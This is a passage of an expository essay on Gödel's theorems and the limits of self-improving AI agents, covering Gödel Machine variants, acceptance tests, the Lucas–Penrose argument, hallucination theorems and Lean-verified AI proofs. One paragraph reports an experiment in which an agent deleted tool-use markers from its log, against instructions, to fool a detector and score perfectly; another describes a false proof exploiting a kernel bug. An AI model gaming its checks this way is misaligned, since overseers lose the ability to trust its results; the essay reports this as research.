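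*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an agent's score predicts its descendants' performance. For the selection methods of two earlier systems, the correlation was only 0.27 to 0.44. Wang and colleagues instead rate an agent by the pooled test results of the agent and all its descendants so far, which raised the correlation to 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. Their system found a better agent on SWE-bench Verified than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, in less than half the computing time.

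They also prove that a system could imitate the Gödel machine's decisions if it knew the exact expected score of the best agent that each line of descent would produce. The result assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that producing proofs uses no resources. Their system only estimates this expected score from past results, so it has none of the Gödel machine's guarantees.

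In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent more evidence to use when it edits itself. It can compare its attempts at several tasks, or study how an agent from another lineage attempted the same task. The agent's success rate rose from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and from 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks, where the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% from the same start. Liu and colleagues then tested both systems' Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks that neither system had used. Their agent's score rose from 16.7% to 26.7%, but the Huxley-Gödel agent's fell to 13.3%. The sample was small, so that fall may be chance, but many accepted changes had raised the Polyglot score without raising the SWE-bench Pro score.

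Other systems change how agents share or apply what they learn. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, a system that pools the experience of two parents in each round. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) makes the whole editing procedure part of the code that the agent can change. The system learned to predict which research papers a conference would accept, with 71% accuracy on new papers. The initial agent scored zero, but only because its answers were in the wrong format. An editing procedure developed on paper review and robotics also produced better agents for grading mathematics. The main experiments kept the tests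 and the rule for choosing parent agents outside the editable code, so that an agent could not raise its score by changing the tests.

### Errors that build up over many rounds

A test on a limited number of tasks can favour a worse agent by luck, and over many rewrites even a small risk of this adds up. A stricter test lowers the risk but rejects more real improvements. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) proposes limiting the expected share of accepted changes that do unacceptable harm. With a limit of 10%, for example, no more than a tenth of accepted changes would do such harm on average. This keeps more useful changes, but one harmful change could still be disastrous.

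A designer may also misread a higher score, taking more efficient search for an ability to solve more tasks. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, compared two ways of searching for a correct repair to small logic programs. In the largest setting, an agent that tried candidates in order needed 1,094 checks on average, while one that remembered the inputs on which earlier candidates had failed needed about ten. With a limit of 100 checks, the second agent would score far higher, but given enough checks both could solve the same 2,187 tasks. Lu adds that a higher score is not enough to show that a new version will do better in actual use. The designer also needs fresh tests, a limit on errors over the whole series of selections, and an allowance for differences between the tests and real conditions.

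### Do contrived candidates matter?

An engineer might object that nobody submits a program that runs the reviewer and then does the opposite. Despite Rice's theorem, useful compilers exist, and they routinely replace code with faster code that does the same thing. Moser and colleagues agree that their theorems concern the worst case. The theorems are compatible with self-improvement and with good gates for restricted kinds of change.

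A self-improving system searches for changes that pass its acceptance test rather than proposing changes at random, and some of the changes that pass are ones the test accepts by mistake. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is a real improvement, and the test accepts all of these and correctly rejects 99.5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 proposals, it accepts 100 real improvements and about 500 mistakes, so about five in six accepted changes are mistakes. This proportion can rise if the system also learns from which changes the test accepts.

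In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run. Zhang and colleagues set the system to eliminate this fault. To detect it, they inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the tool output was fake. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the markers from the log, against its instructions, so the detector found nothing even though the model was still producing fake output. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when they did not.

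That agent did not need to simulate the gate or refer to its own code, so the case resembles the six-task series more than the contrary candidate. The theorem shows that every automatic gate for unrestricted programs makes mistakes, but not that a search will find them. How easily a search finds them depends on the particular gate and on how much of it the proposer can change or learn. The same experiment also produced an agent that scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the fault without tampering with the markers, but a gate that took the highest score would have selected the agent that cheated.

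## Do the theorems limit today's AI systems?

Today's AI systems are programs, so no automatic test can recognise every improvement to them. Some writers draw much larger conclusions from Gödel's theorems, including that no machine can match a human mathematician and that language models will always make things up. These conclusions depend on premises about minds or models that do not follow from the theorems.

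### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's first theorem shows that minds differ from machines. On his account, a machine that proves theorems cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, but a person can see that the sentence is true. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. McCullough (1995) sets out Penrose's version in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, a review of the second book.

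1. Suppose a formal system F proves exactly the mathematical statements that Penrose finds unassailably true, and Penrose knows this.
2. Penrose cannot reasonably doubt the basis of his own beliefs, so he holds that F is sound.
3. If F is sound, its Gödel sentence G is true and F does not prove it.
4. Penrose therefore finds G unassailably true although F does not prove it, which contradicts step 1.

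Penrose concludes that no such F exists, and that no program can reproduce human mathematical reasoning.

Step 3 gives people no advantage over machines. PA itself proves "if PA is consistent, then G", and a program can make the same inference about any other system it examines. The person gets further only by knowing that their own reasoning is consistent, which step 2 assumes.

McCullough rejects that step. The argument requires that human mathematical reasoning be sound and that its soundness be an unassailable truth. Without the second premise, it shows only that if our reasoning is computable, then either it is unsound or we cannot know both which system describes it and that this system is sound. Someone who learned that an enormous program matched their mathematical judgement exactly could reasonably wonder whether the program contained a mistake. Mathematicians have misjudged their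 own foundations before. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls the crisis that began in 1901 when Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

McCullough uses a thought experiment to show why a careful thinker cannot be certain of being sound. A probe in a subject's brain flashes a "yes" light or a "no" light according to which answer the subject believes. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the subject believes it will not, the light flashes and the belief is false. So if the subject's beliefs are sound, the correct answer is no, but the subject can't believe it. A subject who reasons "my beliefs are sound, so the light will not flash" makes the light flash and is therefore wrong. More thought does not help, and the same result holds for a machine.

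Penrose's suggestion that the brain might use physics no computer can simulate does not avoid the problem either. If science provides a formula, computable or not, that picks out the statements an ideal human would find unassailable, the diagonal lemma gives a Gödel sentence for that human, and certainty about one's own soundness leads to the same contradiction. If Penrose's argument worked, it would rule out every mathematical theory of the mind, including one based on new physics.

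The argument was also supposed to explain why AI would fail. Aaronson (2026) observes in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks defined well enough to judge. Nobody had to build self-reference into the networks, the hardware or the training. The models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem because they learned to discuss almost everything. Aaronson compares this with electronic computers, which can run programs on their own code even though no engineer added that ability separately.

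A defender of Penrose could answer that these systems perform well without understanding anything, but then the argument would no longer imply that machines will fail at some task. As McCullough points out, Penrose never identified a task that people can do and no computer can.

### Why a language model is not a formal system

Logicians call a set of statements a theory only if it is closed under deduction, so a theory containing A and A → B also contains B. A language model generates text by repeatedly calculating a probability for each possible next piece and sampling one. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the model's statements are closed under deduction. A model may affirm A and A → B, then deny B. It may also answer yes to a question in one wording and no in another.

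A contradiction also doesn't spread through a model's answers as it would in classical logic. A model that gives two different dates for the same battle does not then assert that 0 = 1. If we took everything a model would ever assert as axioms and added all their consequences, the resulting theory would almost certainly be inconsistent, and so complete only in the trivial sense that it proves every statement.

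Gödel's theorems assume consistency, and a language model's outputs need not be consistent, so the theorems do not restrict what it can say. A model can print PA's Gödel sentence and correctly call it true. It can also state that its own answers are reliable. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because it only concerns proofs, but the statement is not evidence that the answers are reliable.

### What holds for every program

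A weaker limit does apply to language models. Any program that prints statements of arithmetic must either print a false one or leave out a true one, whether the program is a neural network, a team of agents or a simulation of a mathematician's brain. Otherwise we could use it to solve the halting problem, as we could a sound and complete formal system.

This limit is mild in practice. It guarantees only that a system misses at least one truth, which may not interest anyone. It also applies only when there are infinitely many possible questions. A model that accepts prompts of at most a million symbols can receive only finitely many prompts, so a table with the right answer to every yes-or-no question among them exists, although no program can produce such tables for every prompt length.

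The limit also cannot explain ordinary mistakes. When a model gets a multiplication wrong, the cause cannot be that it is a program, because a pocket calculator also runs a program and gets the answer right.

### A theorem about exam scores

In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) considers a sequence of AI systems, each able to solve every task the previous one could. A system's capability is the probability that it solves a task drawn from a fixed distribution. The main theorem states that the gain in capability from one system to the next must tend to zero. This follows because the gains are never negative and, since a probability cannot exceed 1, they add up to at most 1.

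The same is true of any series of exam scores that never fall. The theorem does not imply that the gains become small by any particular point, or that each is smaller than the last. Ten systems could improve by one percentage point each and the next by eighty. The series could also end with a system that solves every task. A small gain can still matter a great deal, since going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures.

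In a separate argument about incompleteness, the paper assumes that each system reasons with a consistent formal theory that has listable axioms and enough arithmetic, which a language model does not do. For each theory, Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem provides a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. Majumdar concludes that the whole system cannot solve the task of deciding whether that sentence is true. But the proof establishes only that the system cannot solve the task by formal proof, and it may still solve it in some other way. The conclusion would follow if the paper counted a logical question as solved only when the theory settles it, but then a system that reached the right answer in some other way would count as failing.

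It also does not follow that some question stays out of reach of every system, because the next system can add the missing sentence as an axiom. For example, suppose the nth system uses PA plus the first n statements from a list of all arithmetical truths. Every system in the series meets Majumdar's assumptions, yet each truth is provable from some point on. No program could generate this series. If a single program generated all the theories in a series, some sentence would remain undecided in every one of them, but the paper does not assume that such a program exists.

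### Chaos and incompleteness

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines incompleteness with the fact that small errors grow quickly in chaotic systems. If an initial error ε grows at least as fast as Cεe^(λt), an agent that can tolerate an error of δ can predict no further ahead than

T = (1/λ) × ln(δ/Cε).

For example, if λ is 1 per day, C is 1 and the agent can tolerate an error a thousand times the initial one, T is about 6.9 days. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely extends T to only about 9.2 days.

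This formula is standard. Ganguly's new claim is that an agent whose reasoning is a consistent formal system cannot calculate, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead it can predict. Ganguly claims no new result about incompleteness or chaos separately. The paper only sketches a proof, stating that the question "relates to the halting problem" without showing how solving one would solve the other.

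The formula for T also makes the comparison doubtful. It puts an upper limit on how far ahead the agent can predict, so an agent that knew λ and C would need to check only a limited stretch of time, though it would have to do so for every starting state. The halting problem, by contrast, is hard because there is no computable limit on how long a program may run before it stops. The claim might still be true if the agent cannot find out λ and C.

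Even a full proof would show only that no single method works for all environments. Forecasters can still measure how far ahead a particular weather model is useful by comparing its old forecasts with the weather that followed. Ganguly also suggests that language models make errors in long chains of reasoning for similar reasons, but calls this interpretation "illustrative rather than empirical".

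### Must language models hallucinate?

Researchers say that a language model hallucinates when it produces false or unsupported statements. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, models the parts of a language model as bidders that compete to influence its answer. The paper asks for four properties:

- The answer truthfully reports what the parts know.
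- It is no more confident than their knowledge supports.
- Every relevant part has a reason to contribute.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

When all the parts contest a fact they share, no way of combining them achieves all four. The proof uses auction theory, not Gödel's theorems. Karpowicz compares the result with Gödel's, but explicitly presents the comparison as speculation.

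Two further theorems measure the excess confidence in other models of the process. One uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that an averaged forecast does better than its parts do on average. If two forecasts give the correct next word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their average is 0.7. The logarithmic loss of the averaged forecast, a standard penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, is about 0.36, while the two separate losses average about 0.40. This gap arises because the averaged forecast is better, so it is not in itself a sign of error.

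The theorems concern confidence relative to a chosen way of dividing the model into parts. Karpowicz states that they do not prove that an answer must be false, and that the obstruction to having all four properties disappears when the parts do not compete. In the paper's example, a model has information that two countries held talks and that one wanted a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. The model can report exactly that. The theorems do not require it to invent an agreement, even if users might prefer one.

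Other work that Karpowicz reviews does rely on Gödel. Banerjee and colleagues argued in 2024 that a language model cannot verify its answers because its training data are incomplete. But missing facts in training data are a different kind of incompleteness from Gödel's, in which a formal system can neither prove nor disprove some statement in its language, and neither kind implies the other.

A statistical result is more informative about everyday errors than the incompleteness theorems, which give no error rate. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that when a calibrated model states facts of a given kind, it hallucinates at a rate at least about as high as the fraction of those facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. The bound can be large or small depending on the data,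 and it matters less for mathematics, where a model can work out an answer it never saw.

### An unreliable search with a reliable checker

In mathematics, a model that often makes mistakes can still produce results we can trust, if a separate program checks them. The most popular such program among mathematicians is Lean, which Duclaux and colleagues used to check their theorems about programs that read each other's code. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean relies on a small component called the kernel, and a proof counts only if the kernel accepts it. If the kernel works correctly, the model only wastes time when it guesses wrong, contradicts itself or follows a hopeless idea for hours.

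Checking proofs in Lean makes a practical difference. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the company has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

The best-known example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It states that every zero of the zeta function, other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of 1/2. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, which consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

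Other mathematicians checked the proof within a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker checked it in three and a quarter minutes on 64 processor threads. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on 21 November, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several checkers had accepted the proof.

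On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. A day later, Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels had accepted it. A first proof can therefore be far longer than necessary, and we can infer little from its length about the length of the shortest proof.

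Ganguly's suggestion that errors must build up in long reasoning does not apply here, because the kernel rejects a proof at the first invalid step. Understanding the proof takes longer, and Rubinstein's working guide to it had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove.

### What a person still has to check

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for n ≥ 3 no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because experts had already examined it in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The formal statement of another recent result, the classification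 of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports no encounter so far with anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated of them.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that no program can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text into Lean, and that this problem is harder than the halting problem. They also found that the Lean proof OpenAI published with its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. Such a mismatch means that Lean has not checked the written argument, but the theorem is still proved if its Lean statement is correct, because a proof's validity does not depend on where it came from.

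The checker can also be faulty, and the search may then find the fault instead of a proof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar published in July 2026. It exploited an error in the code of Lean's kernel, not in Lean's logic. An outdated version of an independent checker accepted it too, because of an unrelated error. The Lean developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the problem.

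### What the checker's consistency rests on

Lean's developers responded by adding checkers that come with their own proofs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude, closely supervised by Breitner, wrote one called con-leche and proved it consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that set theory is itself consistent.

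Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If Lean could prove, with no added assumption, that a checker for all of Lean's logic never accepts a contradiction, it would have proved its own consistency and so, by the second incompleteness theorem, would be inconsistent. A verified program can replace a faulty one, but trust in the underlying axioms needs another source.

We know fairly precisely what we must assume to trust Lean. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) restates the result that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent. These cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The two systems also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Lean can therefore prove that weaker systems are consistent. For example, Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, uses only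 part of Lean's logic to prove that ZF is consistent. It follows that Lean can prove that a machine searching ZF for a contradiction never halts, which ZF cannot prove.

A language model combined with Lean's kernel is subject to the incompleteness theorems, even though the model alone is not. The combination outputs only theorems of a formal system with listable axioms. If Lean's logic is consistent, the combination cannot prove that consistency, however much the model improves.

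### An old problem need not be undecidable

The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years before it turned out to be provable. As with the value of BB(5), the long wait was only weak evidence that no proof existed.

There was also a reason not to expect a proof that the hypothesis is undecidable in PA. Mathematicians have long known that the hypothesis is equivalent to a "for all" statement about numbers, and a program can check each instance. If the hypothesis were false, some number would fail the check, and PA could prove this by calculation. So anyone who proved that PA can neither prove nor refute the hypothesis would also have proved the hypothesis true.

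The same fact reduces the trust that the Lean proof requires. If the hypothesis were false, Lean could verify a counterexample, which would contradict the theorem. Lean's logic therefore only has to be consistent, not sound in general, for the result to be true. The Lean proof does not settle whether PA can prove the hypothesis.
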